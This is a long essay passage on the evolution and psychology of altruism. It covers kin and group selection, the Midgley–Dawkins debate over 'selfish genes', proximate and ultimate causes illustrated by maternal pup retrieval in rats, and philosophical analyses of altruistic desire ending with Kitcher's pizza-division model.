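Kin selection and the newer models of group selection are mathematically equivalent in most cases, if not all. The geneticist George Price's equation splits the change in a trait into a part due to differences within groups and a part due to differences between them, and Hamilton used it to restate his own theory. Sober and Wilson take this to show that altruism among kin evolves by group selection. Trivers thinks the group version loses information, because an average over the whole group hides how Hamilton's r differs from one relative to another, and these differences can lead selection to favour treating a sister differently from a cousin. He also points out that relatives share genes throughout the genome, while altruists brought together in other ways may match at only a few genes, so the sacrifice would not help most of their other genes spread.

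Evidence could settle how strong selection between groups has been. Trivers expects it to be weak wherever even modest numbers of animals move between groups, since migrants make the groups more alike, and he complains that the book hardly discusses migration. Sober and Wilson answer that dividing selection into its components shows selection between groups to be an important force, especially in human evolution. Trivers has the stronger argument, because identifying a component does not show how strong it is, and Sober's own example shows how much the outcome depends on how often groups split. Biologists have not settled the wider argument either. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson (no relation to David Sloan Wilson) attacked kin selection theory in *Nature*, and a large group of biologists defended it there the following year.

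None of the quantities in these models is a motive. x, b and c are numbers of offspring, and p, q, r and w are probabilities of meeting an altruist, sharing a gene or meeting again. Trivers thought the half of *Unto Others* about motives was a waste of time, but he agreed with the book that group selection could produce psychologically selfish mechanisms and that individual selection could produce unselfish ones. The 100 altruists in the first example would have averaged 12 offspring each whether they helped out of love or out of vanity.

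## What "selfish" means when it is said of a gene

The models of helping contain no motives, but biologists describe their results with "selfish", a word that usually refers to motives. Early in *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins defined an entity as altruistic if it behaves in a way that increases another such entity's welfare at the expense of its own, and selfish if it does the opposite. By "welfare" he meant chances of survival. He added that these definitions were "behavioural, not subjective" and that he was not concerned with the psychology of motives.

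Under this definition almost anything can be selfish or altruistic. *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (Dawkins, 1981) gives the example of an oak tree that grows fewer leaves than would be best for it and so casts less shade on nearby saplings. The oak is an altruist even though it has no feelings. If the saplings were its close relatives, selection might favour the trait.

A gene survives as a line of copies, since each particular stretch of DNA perishes with its cell. It competes with its alleles, the alternative versions that can occupy the same place on a chromosome, because when one allele becomes more common in a population, the others become rarer. A selfish gene is one whose effects lead to more copies of it and fewer of its alleles. Except for those that spread by luck, all genes that have become common fit this description, including those that make mothers produce milk.

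Most biologists now measure welfare in offspring instead of survival. A bird that risks her life to defend her chicks is an altruist by Dawkins's 1976 wording but usually not if we count offspring, though the genes that make her do it are selfish in both cases.

### "Born selfish"

Dawkins gave his definition on the fourth page of *The Selfish Gene*. By then he had compared our genes to successful Chicago gangsters, said we should expect "ruthless selfishness" in them, and added that this "will usually give rise to selfishness in individual behaviour". He had also warned readers who want a generous society that they "can expect little help from biological nature", and continued, "Let us try to teach generosity and altruism, because we are born selfish."

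At the end of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins suggested that people might learn to cultivate "pure, disinterested altruism", which he said "has no place in nature" and had never existed before. The philosopher Mary Midgley (1983), in *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, concluded that he was now talking about motives, because the book describes plenty of animal behaviour that is altruistic by his own definition.

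Dawkins eventually withdrew the sentence. In his introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition (2006), he wrote that "born selfish" was misleading and asked readers to mentally delete that "rogue sentence" and others like it. He explained that in 1976 he had not yet thought clearly about the difference between replicators (in practice, genes) and vehicles (usually the bodies that carry them).

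### The quarrel in *Philosophy*

Much of this had come up decades earlier, in a five-year argument in the journal *Philosophy*. It began when J. L. Mackie (1978), in *The Law of the Jungle*, recommended Dawkins's book to moral philosophers. Mackie said at the outset that he was not asking about animals' conscious motives. He then described one of Dawkins's models, in which birds need one another to remove dangerous ticks from their heads. "Suckers" groom any bird that needs it. "Cheats" accept grooming but never give it. "Grudgers" groom strangers and birds that have groomed them, but refuse any bird that has cheated them. If there are only suckers and cheats, the suckers die out. With enough grudgers at the start, the cheats flourish until they have wiped out the suckers, then die out too.

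Mackie went on to say that suckers are saints. Socrates and Jesus told people to repay evil with good, and since suckers allow cheats to persist, the model seemed to him to give "fresh support" to Nietzsche's low opinion of Christian morality. He quickly qualified this, warning that conclusions from biological models cannot simply be applied to human beings. But the comparison had already shifted from behavior to motives, since we call people saints partly because of their motives, while a sucker is any bird that grooms all comers, for any reason or none.

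Midgley replied with a furious article, *Gene-juggling* (1979), in which she wrote, "Genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous." She added that Dawkins's central point was that human emotions are exclusively self-interested. She badly misread *The Selfish Gene*, which is mostly about other animals and excludes emotions from its definition of selfishness. *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins* cites Andrew Brown, a writer usually sympathetic to Midgley, against her on this point.

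Midgley's argument about metaphor was much better. She wrote that a scientific model is a metaphor that someone has carefully pruned. Biologists talk about "mechanisms" in the body, for example, but they have removed the implication that a mechanism needs an inventor, and they aren't entitled to restore it when it suits them. Everyone agrees that conscious motives must likewise be removed from the metaphor of selfish genes, but the inference from "genes are selfish" to "people are selfish" depends on those motives.

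Mackie and Dawkins both replied to Midgley in October 1981, Mackie in *Genes and Egoism*. Dawkins said that biologists use "selfish" as a technical term, not even as a metaphor, much as physicists attribute "charm" to some particles. He doubted that human emotions are fundamentally selfish, and he disapproved of egoism as an ethic. He said the gangster comparison was about genes, and that he could have used a man who had risen to the top of the Church of England instead, because his point was only that we can learn something about a survivor from the world he has survived in. These points are fair, but his eighteen-page reply does not mention the "born selfish" sentence, which Midgley had quoted and italicized.

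In 1983 Midgley apologised for losing her temper. She accepted that biologists use "selfish" as Dawkins does, and that Mackie had avoided psychological egoism. But she still thought the usage was bad, arguing that a technical sense ought to be part of a word's normal meaning, and that the normal meaning of "selfish" centres on motive. Physicists can safely say "charm" because nobody could take a statement about quarks in the everyday sense, but many statements about selfishness make sense either way, especially those about people. She advised writers who must borrow such a word to keep it away from emotive ones like "ruthless", and above all out of the title.

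Dawkins was right that his definition fixes what the theory means, and that the theory does not imply egoism. But he had not kept to the definition. In the book he also wrote as if genes had aims of their own, promising that he could always put this "sloppy language" into proper terms. That is a metaphor, despite what he said in 1981, and the promise to translate it makes it legitimate. In gene terms, however, "born selfish" means that we are born with genes that have outlasted their rivals. This is true of even the kindest person alive, and it is no reason to teach anyone generosity. The advice to teach generosity makes sense only if "selfish" has its everyday meaning, so Midgley was right about the "born selfish" sentence.

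### Selfish parts and generous wholes

Even without the ambiguity, the inference from genes to people would fail because it commits the fallacy of composition, which is to assume that a property of the parts also belongs to the whole. An elephant is visible even though each of its cells is too small to see. Some properties do carry over, as when a wall of red bricks is red, so we need a reason to think that selfishness does too. Dawkins himself pointed out that even if genes had selfish emotions, it would not follow that human beings had them.

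We have good reason to think that selfishness does not carry over from a gene to the organism it is in. Suppose a rare gene makes a bird give up one chick of its own to help its full sister raise three more. By Hamilton's rule the gene will spread, since r (1/2 for full sisters) is greater than c/b (1/3). Judged by the same behavioural standard, the gene is selfish because it has become more common at its alleles' expense, but the bird is altruistic because it has lowered its own reproductive success and raised its sister's.

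None of this shows what the bird wants, if it wants anything. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Pinker says that people who take all love to be hypocritical confuse the real motives of the person with the metaphorical motives of the genes. He adds that genes are not puppetmasters, but served as the recipe for the brain and body and then got out of the way. The comparison is helpful because nobody expects a cake to contain the cook's reasons for writing the recipe.

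### A gene that harms its carriers

Genes and the bodies they are in usually do well or badly together. A mouse has two versions of most genes, one from each parent, and each version normally goes to about half of the mouse's offspring. Neither version then has an advantage in being passed on, so a gene generally becomes more common by helping the mouse or its relatives have more young. Midgley stressed that genes depend on one another, which is true most of the time.

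But there are exceptions, which geneticists call selfish genetic elements. These are stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission while harming the rest of the genome, and often the organism. One of the best-known examples is the t-haplotype of the house mouse, a block of genes that mice inherit together. A male with one copy often passes it to 90 per cent or more of his offspring. Some genes in the block impair the swimming of all his sperm, but another protects the sperm that carry the block, so most of the sperm without it fail to reach an egg. Females with one copy pass it to only about half of their offspring.

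Suppose that ordinary mice have 10 offspring each and that carriers of the t-haplotype have only 8, because of some harm it does. A male carrier passes it to 90 per cent of his offspring, or 7.2 on average, and a female carrier passes it to half of hers, or 4. The average for the two sexes is 5.6, compared with 5 for a copy of the ordinary version in an ordinary mouse. So the t-haplotype spreads while it is rare, even though its carriers have a fifth fewer offspring.

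The t-haplotype cannot take over completely. Once it is common, carriers often mate with each other, and 45 per cent of their embryos (0.9 × 0.5) receive two copies. With many variants these embryos die before birth, while with others they survive but the males are sterile. A gene elsewhere in the genome that blocked the whole process would tend to spread, because it would be passed on to more surviving young.

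If a gene's "interests" are whatever would increase the number of its copies, and a mouse's are whatever would help it live and breed, the two can conflict, as they do here. "Selfish" also has a narrower meaning in this case, which is that the gene spreads at the expense of the rest of the genome. Genes for milk are selfish in Dawkins's sense too, but they benefit the young without spreading at the rest of the genome's expense.

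The t-haplotype is about as selfish as a gene can be, and it gets its advantage by acting on sperm. A male that carries it need not be greedier or more aggressive than his brothers, even though carriers are the animals we should most expect to behave selfishly if selfish genes made selfish animals.

### Whether the word is worth keeping

Asking what would benefit a gene has let biologists explain why relatives help each other and why organisms carry DNA that seems to do nothing for the body. In 1980 *Nature* published two papers, one of them by Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick, which proposed that much of this DNA persists simply because it is good at getting itself copied. Orgel and Crick called theirs "Selfish DNA: the Ultimate Parasite", as Dawkins pointed out to Midgley. Koen Tanghe (2025), in *The Selfish Gene at 50*, counts the gene's-eye view among biology's important insights, although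 he thinks Dawkins put it forward for the wrong reason, as an argument against group selection.

The idea does not depend on the word "selfish". Midgley suggested several alternatives, including "self-replicating" and "competitive". "Self-replicating" is too weak, since the genes that lose out also replicate, but "competitive" would convey nearly all of the intended meaning. In his 2006 introduction to *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins said he might have done better to call it *The Immortal Gene*, as the publisher Tom Maschler had advised.

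The word "selfish" is a shortcut. We are all practised at guessing what a selfish person would do, and a biologist can use that skill to guess which effects would help a gene to spread. But the word also makes it easy to slip back into thinking about persons, and biologists do this too. Massimo Pigliucci (2007), in *Primates, philosophers and the biological basis of morality*, remarks in passing that biological altruism is "an oxymoron, according to evolutionary theory". That would be true only if selfish genes always produced selfish bodies, and the bird that gives up a chick for its sister's brood shows that they do not.

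The word "selfish" seems worth keeping for cases like the t-haplotype, where a gene gains at its carrier's expense and nobody will read the word as a moral judgment of the mouse. In writing about people it does more harm than good, because readers can take it in the everyday sense, as Dawkins himself sometimes did in 1976.

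## Evolutionary and immediate causes of helping

The question "Why did she help?" can be about the present or the distant past. In biology, a behaviour's proximate cause is whatever produces it now, such as a hormone, a sound or a wish. Its ultimate cause is the reason selection favoured it in earlier generations. Others had drawn this distinction, but the zoologist Ernst Mayr (1961) made it standard.

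Mayr's example was a warbler that left Mayr's summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were the shortening days, which had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air from the north, which set it off that night. The ultimate causes were that warblers eat insects and would starve there in winter, and that many generations of selection had given this warbler genes that make it respond to the right signals. A screech owl nesting beside it had no such genes and stayed.

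Proximate and ultimate explanations do not compete, though people have often argued as if they did. Mayr quotes the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who disputed earlier writers' claim that a tadpole's legs are an adaptation to life on land. Loeb countered that feeding thyroid gland to a tadpole makes its legs grow at any time, even when it is far too young to live on land. Both explanations can be right, because the hormone explains how the legs grow and life on land explains why frogs evolved a way of growing them.

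In 1963 the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen proposed a finer division. He thought a biologist should ask of any behaviour what mechanism produces it, how it develops during the animal's life, how it helps the animal survive and reproduce, and how it evolved from the behaviour of earlier species. Textbooks such as Boise State University's *Tinbergen's Four Questions* count mechanism and development as proximate, and survival value and ancestry as ultimate.

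### A mother rat fetches her pup

When a rat pup strays from the nest, its mother carries it back in her mouth. Researchers have studied this behavior, called retrieval, since at least the 1930s, and all four of Tinbergen's questions about it now have fairly good answers.

The mechanism involves signals from the pup and hormones in the mother. A pup that has lost contact with its mother calls at about 44 kHz, too high for people to hear, and according to the review *Mother–Young Bonding* these calls prompt her to fetch it. She also uses sight, smell, touch and warmth. The psychologists Frank Beach and Julian Jaynes concluded in *Studies of Maternal Retrieving in Rats III* that she can still retrieve a pup when any one of these cues is missing. In the last three days of pregnancy, her progesterone falls sharply while her oestradiol and prolactin rise. These hormones make her ready to respond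 by acting on the medial preoptic area, a small region near the base of the brain. Jamieson and Kohl (2026), in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, report that damage to this area abolishes retrieval in rats without seriously affecting their movement or perception.

The change in the mother can be sudden. Coria-Avila, Herrera-Covarrubias and colleagues (2022), in *Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals*, describe an experiment in which researchers offered pregnant rats another female's pups. Only a few of the rats retrieved the pups a day before giving birth, but up to 80 per cent did so twelve hours before. None did so at twelve hours if the researchers had put an oestrogen-blocking drug into the medial preoptic area.

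Rats can also develop the behaviour without a pregnancy. Virgin females tend to avoid pups at first, but after about a week of daily contact they retrieve them and even crouch over them as if to nurse. Males do the same. Hormones speed this up. *Failure in the mother-young communication in domestic mammals* summarises experiments in which females without ovaries or a womb took five to seven days to start mothering pups, but only about two if they received oestradiol and progesterone. Practice makes mothers more efficient. *Studies of Maternal Retrieving in Rats II* reports that they hesitated much less on the second day of tests than on the first, and headed more directly for the scattered pups as the tests went on.

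*Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research* explains that newborn mice are blind, deaf and furless, and that their temperature drops rapidly if nothing warms them. Newborn rats are about as helpless. A pup left outside the nest would soon die of cold or hunger, so mothers who retrieved stray pups must have left more descendants than those who did not.

Damage to the medial preoptic area also disrupts maternal care in mice, marmosets and sheep. This suggests that these mammals inherited the same basic circuit from a common ancestor, though the behavior it produces varies. Lambs, for example, can walk soon after birth, so ewes don't need to carry them.

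### Cues instead of genes

A mother rat responds to a pup's calls, smell and warmth, not directly to its genes. She responds to the same cues in other females' pups, as the pregnant rats in the experiment did. Beach and Jaynes (1956), in *Studies of Maternal Retrieving in Rats I*, cite the most extensive laboratory investigation up to that time, from 1933, which concluded that rats do not distinguish their own young from others.

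That conclusion was probably too strong. Moore, Wong and colleagues (1997) gave mothers foster pups from two laboratory strains and found that the mothers retrieved and licked pups of their own strain more readily. In another experiment, mouse mothers also discriminated, taking about 44 seconds to respond to the calls of their own pups and 93 seconds to respond to those of strangers. But smells and calls are still cues that can mislead mothers.

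Sheep show this best because a ewe normally rejects every lamb but her own. Coria-Avila and colleagues report that washing a ewe's newborn lamb makes her less likely to accept it, while washing another ewe's lamb makes her more likely to accept that one. If someone presses on a ewe's cervix by hand, imitating a birth, she may accept a strange lamb as late as 27.5 hours after her own was born, even though the strange lamb is no more closely related to her than before.

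Selection can favor mother rats that rely on cues, even if those cues sometimes lead them to fetch pups that aren't theirs. In a made-up example, a mother finds 100 stray pups in her lifetime, of which 95 are hers. Any pup she leaves will die, and each retrieval reduces her future offspring by a tenth of a pup. If she fetches them all, she saves 95 of her own and loses 10 future ones, a gain of 85. A choosier mother who ignores the five strangers but also mistakes one in ten of her own pups for a stranger gains only about 77. Even a mother who never made a mistake would gain just half a pup more than one who fetched everything. Choosiness is more useful where strangers are common, as they are in a flock with many lambs, which is probably why ewes are choosy.

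### What an animal could be after

De Waal uses the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes against the common claim that animals "cooperate for selfish reasons". He made the argument briefly in *With a Little Help from a Friend* (2007). The fullest version is in *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (2008). It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A benefit can motivate an animal to act only if the animal has experienced it as a result of acting that way, or can foresee it.
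2. Animals cannot connect helping with its effects on their fitness, which come much later, if they come at all.
3. Therefore those effects cannot be what motivates animals to help.

The first premise covers learning and planning. A rat that gets food whenever it presses a lever learns to press. Helping is hard to learn this way because the helper is worse off at first and may benefit only weeks later or never. De Waal adds that an animal has to help before it can learn anything from the results, so learning cannot explain the first time it helps. Planning would require the animal to expect a benefit in return, and he says there is no evidence that animals do.

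The second premise is an empirical claim. Pregnant rats might seem to contradict it, since they build better nests as the birth approaches, but they are almost certainly responding to cold and not preparing for pups, which they may never have seen. The hormones of pregnancy seem to change how warm a rat feels, and a rat that is not pregnant will build the same kind of nest if her surroundings get a couple of degrees colder every few days.

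De Waal compares helping to sex, which evolved because it leads to offspring. As far as anyone knows, animals don't know that mating produces offspring, so they must mate for some other reason, as people do much of the time. He calls this "motivational autonomy" and defines it as "independence of motivation from ultimate goals".

De Waal's definition is better than his explanation of it. He writes that once a behaviour has evolved, its motivation "becomes disconnected" from evolutionary goals, which suggests that the two were once connected. But presumably no ancestor of the rat ever mated in order to have descendants. Autonomy means that the animal's goal is independent of fitness, but selection still matters. De Waal himself says that empathy, his candidate for the motive behind much helping, must lead to advantageous outcomes on average and in the long run.

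This is a good argument against fitness as a goal, but it doesn't rule out many selfish goals. Some returns come quickly, and de Waal accepts that animals often help for immediate gain. Pleasure and relief are immediate, so they easily satisfy the first premise. A mother rat might retrieve a pup because she enjoys it, or because its calls bother her and stop once it is back in the nest.

Rats seem to find retrieving pups rewarding. In *Bar Press Behavior Reinforced by Pup Retrieval*, Viemeister, Pierce and Tyler taught mothers to press a bar to enter a compartment, where they could pick up a pup and take it back to the nest. The mothers kept pressing at a high rate. Jamieson and Kohl report that female rats may press a lever more often for pups than for cocaine. This does not prove that a mother rat is seeking pleasure, since one who simply wanted the pup safe in the nest would press the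 bar too. We also cannot tell which of these she wants from the fact that she knows nothing about fitness.

De Waal allows for such rewards. He mentions the hormone oxytocin, which suckling releases in the mother, and suggests that helping may feel good to an animal that shares another's distress. His comparison with sex is awkward here because the obvious motive for sex is pleasure, which has nothing to do with fitness but can still be entirely about one's own satisfaction. To argue from motivational autonomy to altruism, he also needs his evidence that animals help out of empathy.

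### Carrying out adaptations

De Waal's second premise is not true of people, who know that sex leads to children and can foresee that a favour may be returned. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue more generally that organisms, including people, carry out adaptations and do not pursue fitness. An adaptation is a mechanism that exists because it raised fitness in past surroundings. If the surroundings change, it keeps working in the same way, even if this now lowers fitness.

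Nobody can observe fitness while deciding what to do, because it depends on how many offspring survive years from now. Selection therefore works through motives that can guide someone immediately, such as a taste for sugar or an attachment to a baby.

Contraception separates people's desires from the results those desires used to have. For most of human history, people who desired sex and grew attached to the babies that followed would have had children whether or not they had planned to. Reliable contraception lets a couple have sex without having children.

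Adoption shows the same thing about parental attachment. Adoptive parents hold the baby, hear it cry and look after it every day, and they come to love it much as they would a child born to them. In the past, a baby that someone looked after every day was usually a relative, so a mechanism that responded to daily care would mostly have benefited relatives. A rat that retrieves a stranger's pup may not be able to tell that the pup isn't its own, but adoptive parents love the baby even though they know it is unrelated to them.

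Some people want descendants, and a few may want to spread their genes. This is compatible with Tooby and Cosmides's claim, which is about how selection generally works, not what any one person can come to want. But like de Waal's argument, their claim does not settle whether adoptive parents ultimately want the child's happiness or the pleasure of being with the child.

### Two meanings of "ultimate"

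When philosophers call a desire "ultimate", they mean a final desire. Such a desire is in a person's mind now, and if it moves her to act, it belongs in the proximate explanation of what she does. Biologists' ultimate causes lie in the past and need not be in anyone's mind. Confusing the two leads to an argument like this:

1. The ultimate reason parents care for their children is that doing so spread their ancestors' genes.
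2. What people ultimately want is their ultimate reason for acting.
3. Therefore parents ultimately want to spread their genes, and they care for their children only as a means to that.

Both premises sound true, but "ultimate reason" means an evolutionary cause in the first and a final desire in the second. Also, an instrumental desire disappears once a person stops believing that satisfying it will lead to something else they want, and the conclusion fails this test. Suppose the father who gets up at night learns that the hospital sent him home with the wrong baby. He would hardly stop wanting the baby in his arms to stop hurting. If he had wanted this only to spread his genes, he would no longer have a reason to want it.

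Biologists make it easier to confuse selfish genes with selfish motives when they write about "ultimate goals". De Waal's glossary has a single entry for "ultimate cause or goal", which covers the benefits that an animal or its close kin get from a behaviour. Mayr was more careful, writing that an individual can act purposefully but that historical processes cannot, and selection is a historical process.

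Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends dropping "ultimate cause" for another reason. Some biologists use it for historical causes as opposed to immediate ones, and others use it for a trait's function as opposed to its mechanism. Mayr, for example, counted his warbler's genetic constitution as an ultimate cause, even though those genes were also part of the bird that flew south that August. The term "evolutionary cause" would at least keep readers from thinking of desires.

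### Causes that run both ways

Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, agree with Mayr that "how" and "why" are different questions whose answers do not compete. But they reject the conclusion many biologists draw from this, that proximate processes have no place in explaining why a trait evolved. The warbler migrates because of the winter, and migrating does not change the winter. Peacocks' tails, by contrast, evolved because peahens preferred showy males, and the peahens' preferences evolved along with the tails. So the proximate cause of a peahen's choice is also part of the ultimate explanation of the peacock's tail.

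Culture can have similar effects. When people took up dairy farming, they changed their surroundings in a way that favoured genes for digesting milk. Laland and colleagues think that teaching, imitation and punishment may also have affected how human cooperation evolved. Where people punish cheats, for instance, an inclination to cooperate may raise fitness when it would otherwise lower it.

They were arguing partly against Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, published earlier that year. Scott-Phillips and colleagues hold that ultimate explanations concern why a behaviour exists and proximate explanations how it works, and that we need both. They class cultural transmission as a proximate mechanism, so they think someone who says that people learn a behaviour from one another still has to explain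 why it brings fitness benefits.

Dickins and Barton (2013), in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, replied that Laland and colleagues rely on the distinction they criticise, and that biologists could already explain their examples. The second point is fair about the peacock, since Laland and colleagues admit that biologists already explained sexual selection by feedback of this kind. They complained that biologists treated such feedback as a special case, when it might be the rule. In a follow-up article, *More on how and why*, Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues wrote that the distinction between "how" and "why" "retains explanatory value today". The remaining dispute is mainly about how common such feedback is and how much biologists lose by overlooking it.

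This doesn't much affect the point about motives. If Laland and colleagues are right, motives can help cause evolution. Kindness might spread, for example, because people prefer kind partners. But a motive can influence selection without being aimed at it. A peahen that chooses a showy male affects the tails of the next generation without knowing it.

If anything, their view makes it harder to infer selfish motives from selfish genes. That inference starts from the idea that people help because helping spread their ancestors' genes. But if some concern for strangers spreads because people copy it from one another, part of human kindness may not have that origin.

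## What makes a motive altruistic

Whether a motive is altruistic depends on what the person wants, not on how the motive evolved. Philosophers identify a desire by its content, meaning whatever would have to be true for the desire to be satisfied. If Ann wants her brother to recover from pneumonia, his recovery satisfies her desire, even if she never hears about it.

### Whose good the desire is for

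Sober and Wilson sort desires by the people who appear in their content. A self-directed desire is only about oneself, like the desire to be rid of a headache. Ann's desire is other-directed because its content includes her brother but not her. A relational desire, such as the desire to marry a particular person, is about both oneself and someone else.

Whether a motive is altruistic depends on how the person thinks of the people involved. *Psychological Egoism* (May 2011) describes a man who sees someone with burning hair and wants to help him, without realising that he is looking into a mirror. His desire is other-directed because he thinks the hair is someone else's.

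An altruistic desire has to be for another person's good, since desires about other people can also be malicious, as when someone wants an enemy dead. It also has to be final, meaning that the person wants the other's good for its own sake. Even egoists accept that people sometimes want others to be happy as a means to their own happiness, as Feinberg (1978) points out in *Psychological Egoism*.

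Hedonism is the narrowest form of egoism, since it allows only final desires for pleasure and for avoiding pain. Other egoists can accept that people also want wealth or fame for its own sake. Sober and Wilson defend pluralism, the view that people have both self-directed and other-directed final desires, including some for other people's good. Pluralism is compatible with a great deal of selfishness.

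Egoism is a weaker claim than it may sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism explains that it allows for weakness of will, because someone who gives in to temptation may still be pursuing his own welfare, but badly. Egoism also doesn't imply that everything people do is selfish in the ordinary sense. Nobody would call a tired woman selfish for taking a nap that inconveniences no one, even though she is pursuing her own good.

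Relational desires are harder to classify. Sober and Wilson treat them as a separate category, neither egoistic nor altruistic. May (*Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, 2011) objects with the case of Milhouse, who wants to steal an enjoyable kiss from Lisa and does not care how she feels about it. If everyone's final desires were like his, Sober and Wilson would have to say that egoism was false, even though everyone would be out for themselves.

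May proposes asking instead who has to benefit for the desire to be satisfied. Milhouse's desire is egoistic because only he has to enjoy the kiss. In another of May's examples, Liz wants, for its own sake, to play a game of tennis that she and her friend Tracy both enjoy. Her desire is not egoistic, because Tracy has to benefit too. May also counts it as altruistic, though less purely so than a desire for Tracy's enjoyment alone.

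A motive is altruistic only if the other person's benefit is part of what one ultimately wants. If Milhouse discovered that he could enjoy the kiss only if Lisa did, he might start trying to please her, but his final desire would still be to enjoy the kiss himself.

### Acting on one's own desires

A common argument for egoism is that people always act on their own desires, and so always aim to satisfy themselves. The English bishop Joseph Butler answered it in 1726. He granted that every desire belongs to the person who has it, but argued that calling every desire "self-love" for that reason makes the word useless. A person's own desire may be for someone else's benefit.

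The argument also depends on two meanings of "satisfy". A desire is satisfied when the thing desired happens, while a person is satisfied when he feels pleased. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party held in a cathedral. May adds that the madman might arrange it in his will. If the party then takes place, his desire is satisfied, but he will be dead and feel nothing. The same is true of a grandmother who saves for schooling she will not live to see.

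Schmid (2010), in *Philosophical Egoism*, accepts this answer but questions whether people always act on their own desires. He thinks that when we make room for someone on a park bench, we often act directly on her wish, without first forming our own desire that she be comfortable. We must intend to move, but the desire behind that intention could be hers. Most philosophers would reply that anyone who moves over on purpose must have some desire to do so, however fleeting. If Schmid is right, though, the case against egoism is stronger, because people can act for others even without an other-directed desire.

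### The pleasure of helping

Another argument for egoism starts from the satisfaction that helpers feel. According to a well-known story, Abraham Lincoln was arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. His companion took this as a counterexample. Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the sow worrying about her piglets.

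Lincoln felt better afterwards, but this does not show that he acted in order to feel better. People usually feel pleased when they get something they want for its own sake. A supporter who wants her team to win is delighted when it does, but her delight may be only a by-product.

Butler tried to use this to refute hedonism. He observed that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food. He argued that there would be no pleasure without a prior desire for something other than pleasure, so pleasure cannot be all we want. Many philosophers have thought this argument refuted hedonism.

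The premise is too sweeping, since sugar tastes good and a cool breeze is pleasant whether or not we wanted either beforehand. But the argument would fail even without that problem. Butler's premise gives us this sequence:

desire for food → eating → pleasure

A hedonist can accept it and add one more step at the beginning:

final desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

According to Sober (1992), Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. A hedonist thinks people desire food because they expect to enjoy it. This expectation can come before the desire even if the enjoyment comes after.

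*Butler's Stone* (Tilley 2018) examines an attempt by the Scottish judge Lord Kames to close this gap. Kames argued that a kind deed will not please me unless I want to do it, so I cannot look forward to the pleasure until I already have the desire. But people can expect pleasure from things they do not yet want. A man with no interest in visiting hospital patients might start because a friend he trusts tells him it is deeply rewarding. By the time he enjoys it, he may strongly want to visit patients, but that desire began with an expectation of pleasure.

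Tilley also considers a cruder hedonism, which holds that a desire for food is simply a desire for the pleasure of eating. Butler's argument does no better against this view, because anyone who held it would reject the premise that we ever desire food itself. Clear endorsements of the view are hard to find in print.

Tilley argues that Butler's premise is still useful. Many people become hedonists because they notice that getting what we want is normally pleasant, and they think the best explanation is that we wanted the pleasure all along. If some pleasures arise because we have fulfilled a desire, that explanation is unnecessary, because the pleasure would follow whether we had wanted the thing for its own sake or as a means. So Lincoln's peace of mind is not evidence for either side. It would be more useful to know whether he would have left the piglets to drown if he could have forgotten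 about them at once, and psychologists have designed experiments around questions like this.

### Kitcher's four conditions

In *Varieties of Altruism* (2010), Kitcher asks how a person's desires change when someone else has a stake in what she does, rather than starting with a single desire. He compares a social situation, in which her actions affect the other person, with a solitary counterpart that is the same except that her actions don't affect that person.

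Suppose that A comes home hungry and finds a pizza, and that B, who is also hungry, is there too. In the solitary counterpart, nobody else would be affected if A ate it all. A acts altruistically toward B if she meets four conditions:

1. The desire A acts on is different from the one she would have acted on in the solitary counterpart.
2. It is closer to what she thinks B wants than that solitary desire would have been.
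3. She has it because she perceives what B wants.
4. She does not have it because she expects it to serve the desires she would have had in the solitary counterpart.

Each condition excludes something that could be mistaken for generosity. If A never wanted more than half a pizza, she leaves the rest for B without any change in her desires, so she fails the first condition. If seeing a rival makes her want to eat every crumb, her desires have changed in the wrong direction, and she fails the second. If B's table manners put her off her food, B gets more pizza, but she fails the third because she wasn't responding to his hunger. If she shares so that B will buy dinner tomorrow, she fails the fourth. Kitcher repeats the last two requirements in *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012), where the altruist responds to her perceptions of the other and does not expect to satisfy her solitary wishes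 later.

The first condition is about desires, so an altruist may do what she would have done anyway. A father who would have gone to see a film alone may take his daughter because he wants her to enjoy it. He sees the same film, but for a different reason.

### Dividing the pizza

Kitcher uses the pizza to show how a person might combine her own wishes with someone else's. Suppose that a whole pizza is worth 10 to either person, three quarters 9, half 7, a quarter 1 and nothing 0. A gives a weight of θ to her own wishes and 1 − θ to the wishes she attributes to B. The value she places on a division is then

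θ × (value of her share to her) + (1 − θ) × (value of B's share to him).

The table shows the result for each division, with two examples.

| A's share | B's share | Value to A | θ = 0.8 | θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | None | 10θ | 8 | 6 |
| Three quarters | A quarter | 1 + 8θ | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Half | Half | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A quarter | Three quarters | 9 − 8θ | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| None | Whole | 10 − 10θ | 2 | 4 |

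Even sharing beats taking the whole pizza when 7 > 10θ, which means θ < 0.7. It beats taking three quarters when 7 > 1 + 8θ, or θ < 0.75, so the lower figure decides the matter. If θ is above 0.7, A takes everything. If it is just below, she shares equally, and there is no value of θ at which she prefers to take three quarters. (If θ falls below 0.3, she does best by giving the whole pizza away.)

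A can therefore share equally while caring more about herself than about B. At θ = 0.6 her own wishes count 1.5 times as much as his, but taking his half would add only 3 to the value of her meal and subtract 7 from the value of his. If every slice were worth the same, A would keep the whole pizza whenever θ was above 0.5. So we can infer little from an even split about how much she cares about B, since any weight between 0.3 and 0.7 produces it.

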